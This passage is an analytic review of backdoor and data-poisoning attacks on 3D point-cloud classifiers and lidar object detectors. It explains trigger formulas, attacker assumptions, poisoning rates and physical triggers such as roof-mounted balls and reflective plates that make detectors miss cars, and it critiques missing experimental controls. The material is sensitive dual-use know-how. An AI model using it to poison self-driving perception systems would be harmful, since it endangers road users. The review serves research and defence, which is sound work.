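# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on 3D point-cloud classifiers

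## Point clouds, the classifiers that read them, and how training data is poisoned

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, produced by laser scanners (lidar), depth cameras or stereo reconstruction. Self-driving cars and industrial robots use point clouds to recognise objects by their shape. A point-cloud classifier is a neural network that takes the points belonging to one object and labels the object, for example as a chair or a pedestrian. The network learns from thousands of labelled examples, often gathered from outside sources, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with them. Data poisoning means altering or adding training samples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model learns to output the attacker's label whenever the input contains a certain change, called the trigger, but otherwise behaves normally.

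*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with a self-driving car. An attacker takes a few scans of pedestrians, adds a small ball of points to each, labels them "car" and contributes them to a training dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset still recognises ordinary pedestrians, but it classifies a pedestrian carrying a ball as a car.

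Three groups claimed the first backdoor attack on point-cloud classifiers in spring 2021: Li, Chen and colleagues in March, in *PointBA*; Xiang and colleagues in April; and Tian, Jiang and colleagues in May, in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*. Tian and colleagues make this claim in their abstract, but in their conclusion they claim only the first clean-label attack, meaning one in which every altered training sample keeps its correct label. By date, *PointBA* was first on both counts, since it also contains a clean-label attack. The three groups probably worked in parallel, so none tested its attack against the other two. Their success rates come from different set-ups and cannot be used to rank the methods.

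### How a point cloud differs from an image

An image is a grid in which every pixel has a fixed place and fixed neighbours, and a convolutional network relies on this when it slides the same small filter over each patch. The points of a cloud can lie anywhere (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*), so the filter has no grid to slide along.

The points also have no inherent order. Shuffling the list in which a file stores them leaves the object unchanged, so a network that reads *n* points must give the same answer for all *n*! orderings. The number of points varies from scan to scan, and their density varies within a single scan because of perspective, distance from the sensor and motion.

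Earlier researchers mostly avoided this by converting the cloud into a regular form, either a 3D grid of small cubes (voxels) or pictures of the object rendered from several sides. Voxels round off the exact positions and use a lot of memory. The attacks covered here target networks that read the raw points.

Attackers can't reuse a standard trigger for image classifiers, a small patch of altered pixels, because a point cloud has no pixels. But real scans already contain stray points and partly hidden objects, and Li and colleagues argue in *PointBA* that a trigger can pass for such noise. They also argue that sparse, irregular data is hard for people to inspect, which seems right for a scan of a thousand points.

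### PointNet and its successors

The network behind most of this work is PointNet, which Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, introduced. Its core fits in one line:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\left(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\right)$$

PointNet first applies the same small neural network *h* to each point separately, turning the point's three coordinates into *K* numbers called features (*K* is 1,024 in the standard design). For each feature, it then keeps only the largest value across all points. This gives a single list of *K* numbers for the whole object. The list has the same length however many points the object has, and reordering the points does not change it. A few ordinary layers, *γ*, convert the list into a score for each class.

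Taking the maximum was more accurate than the alternatives that Qi and colleagues tried on a standard benchmark of 40 object classes. It reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for averaging, 78.5% for a recurrent network that processed the points as a sequence, and 45.0% for a plain network given the points in sorted order. The full version of PointNet, which adds two side networks that predict how to align the input and the intermediate features, reaches 89.2%.

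For example, suppose *K* is 2 and *h* maps three points to (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). Taking the maximum of each feature gives (0.7, 0.9). Deleting the point with features (0.5, 0.4) doesn't change this result, because neither of its values is the largest. Adding a point with features (0.6, 0.8) doesn't change it either. Adding one with features (0.95, 0.3) raises the first number to 0.95, which may change the class scores.

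Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maximum values the critical points. They prove that an object has at most *K* of them, and that the output stays exactly the same if the critical points survive and any added points stay within a certain outer shape. In their pictures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton. The proof explains why PointNet copes well with damaged point clouds. In their tests, removing half the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to keep.

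The same property is also a weakness, because a handful of added points can change the result if they set new maxima, no matter how many ordinary points surround them. Averaging would dilute their effect.

Later networks mostly add information about each point's neighbourhood, which the basic PointNet ignores. PointNet++ (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) runs a small PointNet on many overlapping local regions, then on groups of those regions, until it has covered the whole object. DGCNN (Wang and colleagues) links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the point and its offset to each neighbour. At every layer, it links the points again based on how similar their features are. PointCNN (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2018) learns a transformation that weights and reorders the points so that it can apply something like an ordinary convolution. The *PointBA* experiments cover PointNet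 and these three networks; the other two attack papers of 2021 leave out PointCNN.

### Datasets and preprocessing

Most experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories of mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers sample points from the surface of each model, so the clouds are complete, clean and consistently aligned, unlike real scans. ModelNet10 is a ten-category subset with very uneven classes. By the figures in *PointBA*, chairs make up 22.2% of it and bathtubs 2.7%. ShapeNetPart has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, though *PointBA* uses a smaller split of 12,128 shapes for training and 2,874 for testing. Tian and colleagues also used ShapeNetCore v2, which has 51,127 shapes in 55 categories.

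KITTI is the only dataset in this group recorded with real lidar on streets. It contains whole scenes, so Xiang and colleagues first had to cut out the labelled objects. They merged the labels into two classes, "vehicle" and "human", dropped objects with fewer than 256 points and balanced the classes. That left 2,662 objects, 662 of them for testing. The two-class task is easy, since a clean PointNet scores 99.5% on it, so success there is weaker evidence than one would expect from real lidar data.

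Before a cloud reaches the classifier, it usually passes through several steps that can damage a trigger. Subsampling is almost universal, because networks are easiest to train on inputs of equal size. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, each ModelNet40 cloud starts with 2,048 points and the classifier receives a random 1,024 of them, so it never receives exactly the cloud that the attacker prepared. They calculate that if the attacker adds a small trigger of five points and half of all points are removed at random, the chance of losing all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%.

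Normalisation shifts the cloud to centre it at the origin and scales it to fit inside a ball or cube of fixed size. This mostly helps the attacker, because a position in normalised coordinates is in roughly the same place relative to every object.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points unusually far from their nearest neighbours. It works in three steps:

1. For each point, compute the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours.
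2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of those averages over the whole cloud.
3. Delete every point whose average exceeds the mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

Suppose the mean is 0.030, the standard deviation is 0.010 and the limit is 1.1 standard deviations. The cut-off is then 0.041, so SOR removes a point whose neighbours lie 0.050 away on average. Xiang and colleagues tested against a two-sided version with *k* = 2 and the same limit. This version also removes points that sit too close together, here those with an average neighbour distance below 0.019, so a very tight cluster is no safer than a scattered one. Results "under SOR" mean little without the values of *k* and the limit.

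Rotation augmentation turns each object by a random angle during training so that the model tolerates changes of orientation. PointNet turned objects only about the vertical axis, and also jittered each point with random noise of standard deviation 0.02. Tian and colleagues instead drew from the 24 orientations that keep an object aligned with the coordinate axes. The choice matters for any attack that uses orientation as its trigger, because training data with chairs facing every direction may still include none tilted backwards.

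### What poisoning can aim at

Poisoning alters the training data, whereas test-time evasion leaves that data clean and alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. On point clouds, evasion means adding, moving or deleting a few points, usually by following the model's gradients. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction between attacks on the training data and attacks on the test data.

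This kind of evasion depends heavily on knowing the victim's model. Xiang and colleagues note that altered clouds made for one classifier often fail on a second that has the same architecture and training data and differs only in its random starting weights. They suspect that the maximum may select different critical points in the two models, so moving a point that the second model doesn't use has no effect. A poisoner doesn't need the model but does need some access to the training set, and how much else the attacker must know varies by attack.

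Poisoners have different aims. The least selective is to lower the model's overall accuracy. Qiu classes this as a violation of availability, because the system stops being useful to anyone. The owner can easily detect it by testing the model on clean data.

An attacker can instead target one chosen test input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this with photographs in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, with one altered but correctly labelled photo added to the training data. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target photo, the retrained network misclassified the target every time. Average accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points. The set-up favoured the attacker, with more adjustable weights than training examples, and they found the attack much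 harder when all layers were trainable.

A backdoor falls between these. Like the attack on a single input, it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, but it works on an open-ended set of inputs that the attacker doesn't have to choose in advance. Somebody must add the trigger at test time, whereas the target photos of Shafahi and colleagues needed no alteration. A backdoor may also be limited to one source class. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, train theirs to make the classifier label chairs as toilets, while the backdoors in *PointBA* are meant to make it assign any object to the target class.

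The word "targeted" causes some confusion. Shafahi and colleagues use it for attacks on one particular test input, while Qiu uses it for attacks that steer predictions towards a particular category, which would cover most backdoors.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose the target class is "toilet" and the attacker adds the trigger to 200 test objects that are not toilets. If the model classifies 188 of them as toilets, the ASR is 188/200, or 94%.

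Counting objects that already belong to the target class can inflate the success rate. Suppose the test set also holds 20 real toilets, which the model labels correctly with or without the trigger. Counting them as successes barely changes the rate for a strong attack, from 94% to 94.5% (208/220). But a weak attack that fools the model on 20 of the 200 other objects would rise from 10% to 18%. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only objects from the source class. *PointBA* averages over the whole test distribution in its formula, and Tian and colleagues add the trigger to all the test data, so real members of the target class may inflate the lower success rates in both papers.

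Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. Comparing it with the accuracy of the same architecture trained on clean data shows whether the owner would notice the poisoning. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, PointNet scored 88.5% on ModelNet40 without poison and between 88.6% and 88.7% on average with it, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

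The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, but some papers measure it over the target class and others over the whole training set. The clean-label attack in *PointBA* poisons half of the target class. On ModelNet10 that class is "table", which makes up 9.8% of the data, so the attack poisons 4.9% of the whole set. Tian and colleagues poison 30% of every class, and therefore 30% of the whole set. Xiang and colleagues add 15 samples to 8,843 clean ones, about 0.17% of the whole set. The ModelNet10 attack in *PointBA* therefore poisons a smaller share of the whole set than Tian and colleagues' attack, although 50% is the larger figure.

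Chamfer distance measures how far two point clouds differ, and authors use it as a stand-in for visibility. For a clean cloud *X* and its altered version *X′*, Tian and colleagues define it as

$$d(X,X')=\sum_{p\in X}\min_{q\in X'}\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\sum_{q\in X'}\min_{p\in X}\lVert p-q\rVert^2$$

The measure sums the squared distance from each point to its nearest point in the other cloud, in both directions. Moving one isolated point by 0.1 increases the sum by 0.01 in each direction, or 0.02 in total. Adding a new point 0.1 away from the nearest original point increases it by only 0.01, because the altered cloud still contains every original point, so the distances from the original points are all zero.

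The result depends on the number of points, the scale of the coordinates and whether the author sums or averages, so values can be compared within a paper but seldom between papers. Tian and colleagues report 3.81 for their attack, compared with 7.12 and 8.06 for two attacks they adapted from images and video. A person might still immediately spot a change with a low value, such as a small ball floating beside a chair, which adds few points and little distance.

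### Kinds of trigger

Attackers build triggers in roughly four ways. The simplest is to fix one by hand. In the main experiments of *PointBA* the trigger is either a small sphere of radius 0.05 at a set position or a 10° turn about the vertical axis. The paper covers both with a single formula:

$$G(X)=(I-\mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,XA+\mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

*X* is the cloud written as a table with one row per point, and *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix *A* rotates the object, *B* holds the points of the sphere, and *δ* is a list of zeros and ones marking the rows that *B* replaces. If *δ* is all zeros, the trigger is only a rotation. If *A* applies no rotation, the trigger is only the sphere, which replaces at most 5% of the object's points. Xiang and colleagues add their points to the original cloud without replacing any.

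A second way is to optimise the trigger once and share it among all samples. Xiang and colleagues search for the best position for their cluster using a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. They then add the cluster at that position to every object from a given source class. In most of their variants, though, they also adjust the cluster's size to match each object's point density, so the trigger is only partly shared.

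That adjustment is a small example of the third approach, in which the attacker fixes a rule that computes a new trigger for each sample from the object's geometry. Two triggered objects may then have no altered points in common, which makes them harder to detect for any defence that looks for a repeated pattern.

The fourth approach replaces the rule with a trained network. Tian and colleagues' MorphNet takes a clean cloud and a target class and returns a slightly reshaped cloud. Its training balances a small Chamfer distance to the original against a high score for the target class. Because the target class is an input, one network can produce triggers for all 40 classes of ModelNet40. Triggers that differ from sample to sample, whether a rule or a network generates them, are called sample-specific.

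An attacker can alter training samples and test inputs differently. *PointBA* calls the alteration that produces the poisoned training samples the trigger implanting function, and the one the attacker later applies to inputs the trigger activation function. The two functions are identical in the paper's dirty-label attack, where altered samples of other classes receive the target label, but differ in its clean-label attack. In the clean-label attack, the attacker rotates each training sample by its own angle of up to 25°, chosen to make the sample look atypical of its class to the network, and then inserts the sphere. At test time, the attacker only needs to insert the sphere.

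Physical attacks also separate the two functions. An attacker may add a digitally generated ball to the dataset and later carry a real one down the street. Each scan of the real ball will produce a slightly different set of points.

### The control that every success rate needs

A high ASR does not prove that a backdoor exists, because the trigger might fool any classifier, even one trained on clean data. In that case, the attack is evasion and the poison did nothing. Testing the same triggered inputs on a model trained without poison distinguishes the two cases. If the poisoned model assigns 80% of them to the target class and the clean model assigns 2%, the poisoning worked. If the clean model assigns 60%, the backdoor explains at most a small part of the result. Where the two functions differ, this control must use inputs produced by the activation function, since that is what the attacker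 will use.

Shafahi and colleagues make such a comparison by plotting the probability that the clean network and the poisoned network each give to the wrong class for the same target photos. The main texts of *PointBA* and the MorphNet paper report no equivalent figure.

In *PointBA*, by Li and colleagues, the gap is probably harmless for the dirty-label attack. Its ASR exceeds 93%, and there is no obvious reason why a clean network would classify a chair as a toilet in particular when the chair is turned by 10° or has a small sphere beside it. The gap matters more for the clean-label attack, where some results are below 50%.

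The omission is serious for MorphNet because Tian and colleagues train their generator to make a clean PointNet choose the target class, so its outputs are evasion inputs by construction. Much of the 82.4% ASR on a poisoned PointNet could therefore come from plain evasion. The ASR rises with the poisoning rate, which is some evidence that the poison contributes, but settling the matter would require the ASR at a poisoning rate of zero. The ASR drops to 42.4% on a DGCNN and 49.9% on a PointNet++, as one would expect if evasion inputs transfer badly. A backdoor that these architectures learn less readily would produce the same drop.

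Xiang and colleagues come closest to a control. They made evasion inputs on their surrogate model by adding 32 points to each test object, then gave these inputs to classifiers trained on clean data. Success rates were mostly low, and zero or close to it for several class pairs. But a clean PointNet++ assigned 45.0% of the altered vases to the class "curtain", and a clean DGCNN assigned 40.5%. The baseline for an altered point cloud can therefore be well above zero, although these figures do not measure what the backdoor trigger would do to a clean model, because they optimised the added points for evasion, object by object.

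## What the attacker must know and control

An attacker needs some influence over the model's training to plant a backdoor, and a way to get the trigger into the model's input to use it. Published attacks differ in what else they assume, and those assumptions determine who could carry out each attack. For example, a 90% success rate is less alarming if the attack only works when the attacker can rewrite a company's private dataset.

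Most of the evidence from real streets concerns lidar object detectors, not classifiers. A detector receives a scan of a whole street instead of a single object, finds the objects and draws a 3D box around each. Its training labels are therefore boxes with class names, so an attacker can delete or resize a box as well as change its class.

### The assumptions one at a time

Some attackers can read the victim's clean training set. Li and colleagues allow this in *PointBA*, and their clean-label attack also uses a model already trained on clean data to compute the poisoned samples. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read the set. An experiment can give the attacker more access than the paper describes. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) describe an attacker who can only insert a few samples into a detector's training set. But they tune the trigger on 600 frames (single lidar scans)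 from KITTI, including the 16 that they then poison and give to the victim, so their simulated attacker has read part of the clean training set.

An attacker may add new samples or alter existing ones. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who only adds samples, while *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) assumes one who only edits existing scans and labels. Editing leaves the size of the dataset unchanged but requires write access, which is probably harder to get than permission to contribute. Parsons and Li suggest that an attacker could tamper with the data without adding or editing any files, by attaching an object to cars on the street and waiting for the developer's own vehicles to scan them.

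An attacker who controls the labels can teach the false association directly. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) delete the boxes around cars that carry their trigger, so the detector learns to ignore such cars. *Mirage* instead leaves every label correct. The trigger appears in training on cars labeled "car", and later makes the detector report a pedestrian as a car.

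A second version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues falls in between. It keeps the boxes around all real cars and adds unboxed "fake vehicles" that carry the trigger. These are clusters of points that don't look like cars but produce features similar to a car's in the attacker's surrogate model. To see whether people would notice the fakes, the researchers asked 50 participants to mark the vehicles in 50 poisoned scans. Participants picked out the fakes in only 13.5% of the observations.

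Attacks also commonly assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Zhang and colleagues assume this because some driving platforms are open source and an employee might leak the design of others. (Parsons and Li contradict the original paper by listing this attack as black-box, meaning that it needs no such knowledge.) The attacker uses the architecture to train a surrogate and find the best spot for a ball on a car's roof. In a digital test with a ball of radius 0.4 m, the poisoned detector missed 92% of the cars with the ball at that spot and 74% with it at a random spot on the roof, which requires no surrogate. Knowing the architecture therefore added at most 18 percentage points in this test, and a surrogate of a different design would probably achieve some of that gain.

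Xiang and colleagues do not need this knowledge. Neither do Parsons and Li, who optimise their trigger on a detector that reads raw points and use it against PointPillars, which first groups the points into vertical columns.

The strongest assumption is that the attacker controls the training process. Li and colleagues cite attacks on other kinds of model in which the attacker changes the network's structure or the training code. But in their own attack they leave training to the victim, as do Xiang, Zhang, Chaturvedi, Parsons and their co-authors.

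A backdoor attacker must also be able to alter the input at test time, unlike one who only wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. This input can be a camera image instead of a point cloud. *BadFusion* (2024) attacks detectors that combine lidar with a camera, using a trigger in the camera image to change the 3D detection. One variant also works without the matching lidar data, by estimating from the image where the lidar points would fall.

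### Three attackers

These assumptions describe roughly three kinds of attacker. A data donor is one of many contributors and controls a few samples, and perhaps their labels, but cannot see or change the rest of the data. Xiang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both have a donor in mind, such as a car owner who uploads scans.

The plausibility of a donation depends heavily on how many poisoned samples it must contain. Xiang and colleagues used 15 poisoned objects in their ModelNet40 experiments, which is a plausible donation. Zhang and colleagues start from 3,187 clean frames and mostly use a poisoning rate of 14% of the whole set, so their donor must supply about 520 poisoned frames. At a rate of 2%, or about 65 frames, the success rate was still above 50%. A commercial training set is likely to be larger, and the donation would have to grow with it to keep the same share.

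The publisher of a dataset can read everything in it, edit any sample or label, and poison a large share. *MOBA* assumes this kind of attacker and poisons 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training frames, or about 560. The dirty-label attack in *PointBA* also fits a publisher best. For the clean-label version, *PointBA* assumes that the user may check or redo the labels before training, so the publisher no longer controls them. A publisher doesn't know who will train on the data or with what architecture, but the poison can affect every model trained on the data.

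An attacker who supplies the trained model controls the data, the labels, the architecture and the training code. Li and colleagues name pretrained models from untrusted sources as a route for backdoors, and Zhang and colleagues mention dishonest employees of cloud services that train models for customers. The buyer receives only the finished model, so they cannot inspect the training data for suspicious samples. The attacker can also test the backdoor before delivery and retrain the model if the backdoor is weak.

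A supplier can repeat anything a donor or publisher does, and could therefore achieve at least the same success rates on the same model. But the backdoor affects only that model and any others built from it, so a buyer who trains a new network on clean data avoids it.

### The donor's attack, step by step

Xiang and colleagues set out the donor's position in four assumptions:

1. The attacker has no access to the training process and doesn't know the architecture or the other training settings.
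2. The attacker has no access to the clean data that the trainer collected from other sources.
3. The attacker can collect data independently, and this data follows the same distribution as the clean data.
4. The attacker can contribute samples to the training set.

The attacker uses the independent data twice, first to train the surrogate that positions the cluster of added points, and then as a stock of source-class objects to alter, relabel and donate. The trainer merges these poisoned samples *B* with the clean data and trains as usual:

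$$\min_{\Theta}\sum_{(X,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\cup B} L\big(f(X;\Theta),\,y\big)$$

Here *X* is a point cloud, *y* its label, *f* the classifier with adjustable weights *Θ*, and *L* a penalty for wrong answers. Training lowers the total penalty over all samples, including the poisoned ones, so the trainer installs the backdoor without further help from the attacker. The classifier also learns to recognise ordinary objects from the clean samples, so its clean accuracy stays high.

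Because of the second assumption, the attacker cannot know the poisoning rate, and so cannot tell in advance whether they have contributed enough poisoned samples. In the ModelNet40 experiments, 15 poisoned samples made up 0.17% of the whole set, but they would make up only 0.015% if the trainer had 100,000 clean samples.

The third assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy outside the laboratory. Xiang and colleagues leave the trainer 8,843 of ModelNet40's 9,843 training objects, so the attacker presumably had the other 1,000. If so, the two sides' data match because both come from the same collection of computer models. A real donor may own a different lidar, mount it at a different height and drive in a different city. Parsons and Li relax the assumption a little by first training their surrogate on nuScenes, a separate driving dataset, but they then adjust it on cars from KITTI, which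 the victim also uses.

The list omits two requirements for the attack. The trainer must accept the donor's labels, because a pedestrian with a ball becomes harmless, or even useful, training data if somebody corrects the label to "pedestrian". The attacker must also be able to add the trigger after deployment.

### Attacks on one class and attacks on all classes

Because Xiang and colleagues attack a single source class and Li and colleagues attack all classes, their success rates are averages over different sets of objects:

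$$\text{one class: } \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_s}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(m(X))=t)\big] \qquad \text{all classes: } \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(m(X))=t)\big]$$

In both formulas, *m* adds the trigger, *t* is the target class, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the classifier predicts *t* and 0 otherwise. The only difference is that *P<sub>s</sub>* covers objects of the source class and *P* covers all objects.

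An attacker who uses only one source class can choose one that is easy to turn into the target. Suppose there are 39 equally common classes besides the target, and a trigger works on every object in 30 of them but on only 40% of objects in the other nine. The success rate over all 39 is 86%, but an attacker who picks one of the 30 easy classes will report 100% for the same model. Real differences can be large. The *Mirage* trigger made PointPillars report a car in place of 83% of cyclists but only 63% of pedestrians. Parsons and Li give the mean of the two, 73%, in their abstract.

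The attacks also differ in how much poisoned data they use. Xiang and colleagues use 15 samples, all from one source class, so they all train the classifier to make the same substitution. Fifteen samples could not cover all 40 ModelNet40 classes. Li and colleagues give 5% of the whole training set as a typical rate, which would be about 490 objects on ModelNet40.

In a source-specific attack, the attacker wants the trigger to work only on objects from a chosen class, but the trained model may also respond to it on other classes. Suppose the poisoned data contains triggered chairs labeled "toilet" but no triggered tables labeled "table". The network has no examples from which to learn to ignore the trigger on a table, so the backdoor may work there too. A success rate measured only on chairs would not reveal this.

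### Getting the trigger into the input

A digital trigger is a change to the recorded points, so the attacker needs access to the sensor's output before it reaches the model. That is easy when the attacker supplies the input, for instance by uploading a scan to an online service. Assuming such access is strange for a self-driving car, because somebody who can rewrite the car's lidar data could delete a pedestrian or replace the pedestrian's points with those of a real car, and would not need a backdoor.

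A physical trigger is an object in the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the victim's electronics. But the object's trace in the data must persist through several steps before it can affect the model.

A laser scan captures only the side of an object that faces the scanner, and the number of points falls with distance. Chaturvedi and colleagues model a flat plate as a grid whose number of rows and columns is inversely proportional to distance, down to a fixed minimum. Above that minimum, a plate that returns 64 points at 10 m returns 16 at 20 m. Other objects may also block the laser, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues put their trigger on a car's roof.

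Cropping is a further obstacle to attacking a classifier. If a pedestrian holds a ball at arm's length as the trigger, the crop around the pedestrian may leave out the ball, so the classifier never receives it. Xiang and colleagues therefore require the added points to lie close to the object, so that a single box can contain both. Detectors don't have this problem because they receive the whole scene.

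### Tests with real lidar

Zhang and colleagues poisoned PIXOR, a detector that represents the scan as a grid seen from above, and tried to hide a real car from it. They trained it on KITTI with 14% of the whole set poisoned. To make the digital trigger resemble a scanned object, they simulated the laser beams that would hit it from various directions. For the test, they mounted an Ouster OS1-64 lidar on one car and drove it towards a black Honda sedan, from 30 m away to 5 m away. The sedan had either a cargo bag (1.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 m) or an exercise ball (radius 0.4 m) on its roof.

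The table gives the share of frames in which the poisoned detector missed the sedan. "Deleted boxes" and "fake vehicles" are the two poisoning methods described above.

| Object on the roof | Frames | Deleted boxes | Fake vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Cargo bag, 0.1 m off its planned position | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Cargo bag, sedan moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Cardboard box (0.4 m cube) instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
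| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Exercise ball, up to 0.3 m off its planned position | 152 | 90% | not reported |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |

Small errors in placement had little effect on the attack. Swapping the bag for a smaller object weakened it more, although the detector still missed the sedan in most frames. On frames without the bag, the two poisoned detectors found the car 6 and 7 percentage points less often than a clean detector.

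These results are impressive, but they come from one sensor and one target car at close range. Frames from the same drive also look much alike, so 187 frames provide far less evidence than 187 independent trials would. More seriously, Zhang and colleagues report no result for a clean detector tested on the sedan with the bag on its roof. They mention earlier work in which a specially shaped object on the roof hid a car from an ordinary detector. A cargo bag is less likely to do that, but without this control we can't tell how many of the misses the backdoor caused.

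Chaturvedi and colleagues tested a much smaller trigger, an 8 × 12 inch metal plate on a car's rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. Its titanium dioxide paint reflects lidar light strongly, so the trigger relies on reflected intensity as well as shape. They trained the detectors on KITTI scans with a simulated plate, then recorded about 500 real scans with matching camera images at various distances and angles. The attack's success rates were 93.87% for VoxelNet, 94.00% for SECOND and 90.23% for PointPillars.

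In the main experiment, the attacker shrinks the labelled boxes, and Chaturvedi and colleagues define success as the proportion by which the detected boxes shrink. These figures therefore don't measure how often the detectors missed the car. When the attack aimed to make the car disappear instead, the success rate was 95.33% on VoxelNet but 58.33% on MVX-Net, which also uses a camera.

The rates may also come from a test set smaller than 500. Within rounding, 93.87% is 46/49, and the rates for three viewing angles match 11/12, 8/9 and 27/28, whose counts add up to 46 out of 49. If the rates come from these counts, a single scan changes the overall result by about two percentage points. Such counts would also fit badly with the stated definition of success.

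Chaturvedi and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues' attack reaches only 34% to 43% on their recordings. They used their own small plate instead of the bag and the ball from the earlier experiment, so these rates don't contradict the 96% for a cargo bag. The low rates suggest that Zhang's method needs a large object or an allowance for reflectivity.

### Claims that rest on simulation

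Both tests with real lidar targeted detectors, and in both the attacker controlled the labels or boxes. There is less evidence that backdoors in classifiers work in the physical world. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on point-cloud classifiers, including *PointBA* and the attack by Xiang and colleagues, was purely digital. They include a 2021 paper by Bian and colleagues in that group, although its title calls the attack "physically realizable".

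Xiang and colleagues imitate a physical ball by placing random points all over a sphere, although a single lidar would capture only the near side. They argue that the cluster's position matters more than its exact shape. If so, half a ball might work just as well, but a scan of a real ball would be better evidence. Li and colleagues also draw on real scenes to motivate their tilted objects and nearby balls, but they don't test them physically.

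*Mirage* is the most recent of these attacks and has the most demanding goal, since it leaves all labels correct and poisons only 16 of 3,260 frames. Parsons and Li call it a simulation-based proof of feasibility and leave physical tests to future work. Their trigger starts as 250 points filling a sphere of radius 1 m. The points then move freely during optimisation, so they need not lie on a surface that somebody could build. Before insertion, the researchers copy each point four times with tiny shifts and append the resulting 1,000 points to the scan. A solid object of that size would hide whatever stood behind it and return points only from its near side. It would also be about 2 m wide, which is hard to reconcile with their description of it as inconspicuous.

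Adding 1,000 points to a person whom the lidar records with far fewer may be enough to confuse a detector, even one trained on clean data. Parsons and Li count an attack as successful when the detector loses the pedestrian or cyclist and reports a car within 3 m of the trigger. Against PointPillars, the optimised trigger succeeded for 73% of the test objects and a sphere of random points for 42%. But the random sphere made the detector lose every pedestrian and cyclist, compared with 99% for the optimised trigger. The comparison can't show whether the added points alone are enough, because the detector in the random-sphere test had also trained on poisoned data.

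In a separate test on SECOND, with a higher poisoning rate and looser criteria, the random sphere did better than the optimised trigger, at 56.5% against 47.5%. The optimised trigger did better, at 25.5% against 8.0%, only when Parsons and Li raised the minimum confidence for counting a detection from 0.1 to 0.5.

In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own models. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a case of someone poisoning a deployed 3D system. Li and colleagues cite a report that people in industry worry more about data poisoning than about evasion, but that concern isn't evidence of an attack.

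## Fixed triggers made of added points

The simplest trigger is a small ball of points that the attacker adds at the same hand-picked position on every object. Li and colleagues tested one in *PointBA*. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list inserted points and rotation as the two trigger families that early work established.

### The trigger formula

*PointBA* covers both families with one formula:

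$$G(X)=(I-\mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,XA+\mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

*X* is the original cloud, with one row for each of its *n* points. *A* is a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms every point in the same way, and *B* holds the trigger's points. Diag(*δ*) is the *n* × *n* diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the zeros and ones of *δ*, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Multiplying a table by Diag(*δ*) keeps the rows where *δ* is 1 and sets the others to zero. Multiplying by *I* − Diag(*δ*) does the opposite. Each row of the result is therefore either a transformed original point or a trigger point. For example, with three points and *δ* = (0, 1, 0), the first and third points stay in the cloud and the second row of *B* replaces the second point.

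Setting *A* to the identity matrix leaves the original points where they are and gives the added-object trigger:

$$G(X)=(I-\mathrm{Diag}(\delta))\,X+\mathrm{Diag}(\delta)\,B$$

Each "added" point replaces an existing one, so the total number of points stays the same. Li and colleagues choose the replaced points at random and cap them at 5% of the cloud, or 51 points out of 1,024. The removed points are few and scattered, so the object's shape remains recognisable.

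### How much the trigger changes the cloud

Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the change. They measure the size of a table, written ‖*X*‖, by adding up the lengths of its rows. Subtracting the original cloud from the triggered one and rearranging gives

$$G(X)-X=X(A-I)+\mathrm{Diag}(\delta)(B-XA)$$

The first term is the effect of transforming the points, and the second is the effect of replacing some of them. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so bounding each term separately also bounds the total.

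In the first term, the row for point *x<sub>j</sub>* has length ‖(*A* − *I*)ᵀ*x<sub>j</sub>*‖. This is at most σ(*A*ᵀ − *I*)‖*x<sub>j</sub>*‖, where σ, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. In the second term, only the replaced points count. Their number is ‖*δ*‖₁, the sum of the zeros and ones in *δ*. If no trigger point lies further than *r* from the transformed point it replaces, the second term is at most *r*‖*δ*‖₁. Together:

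$$\lVert G(X)-X\rVert\le\sigma(A^{\top}-I)\,\lVert X\rVert+r\,\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

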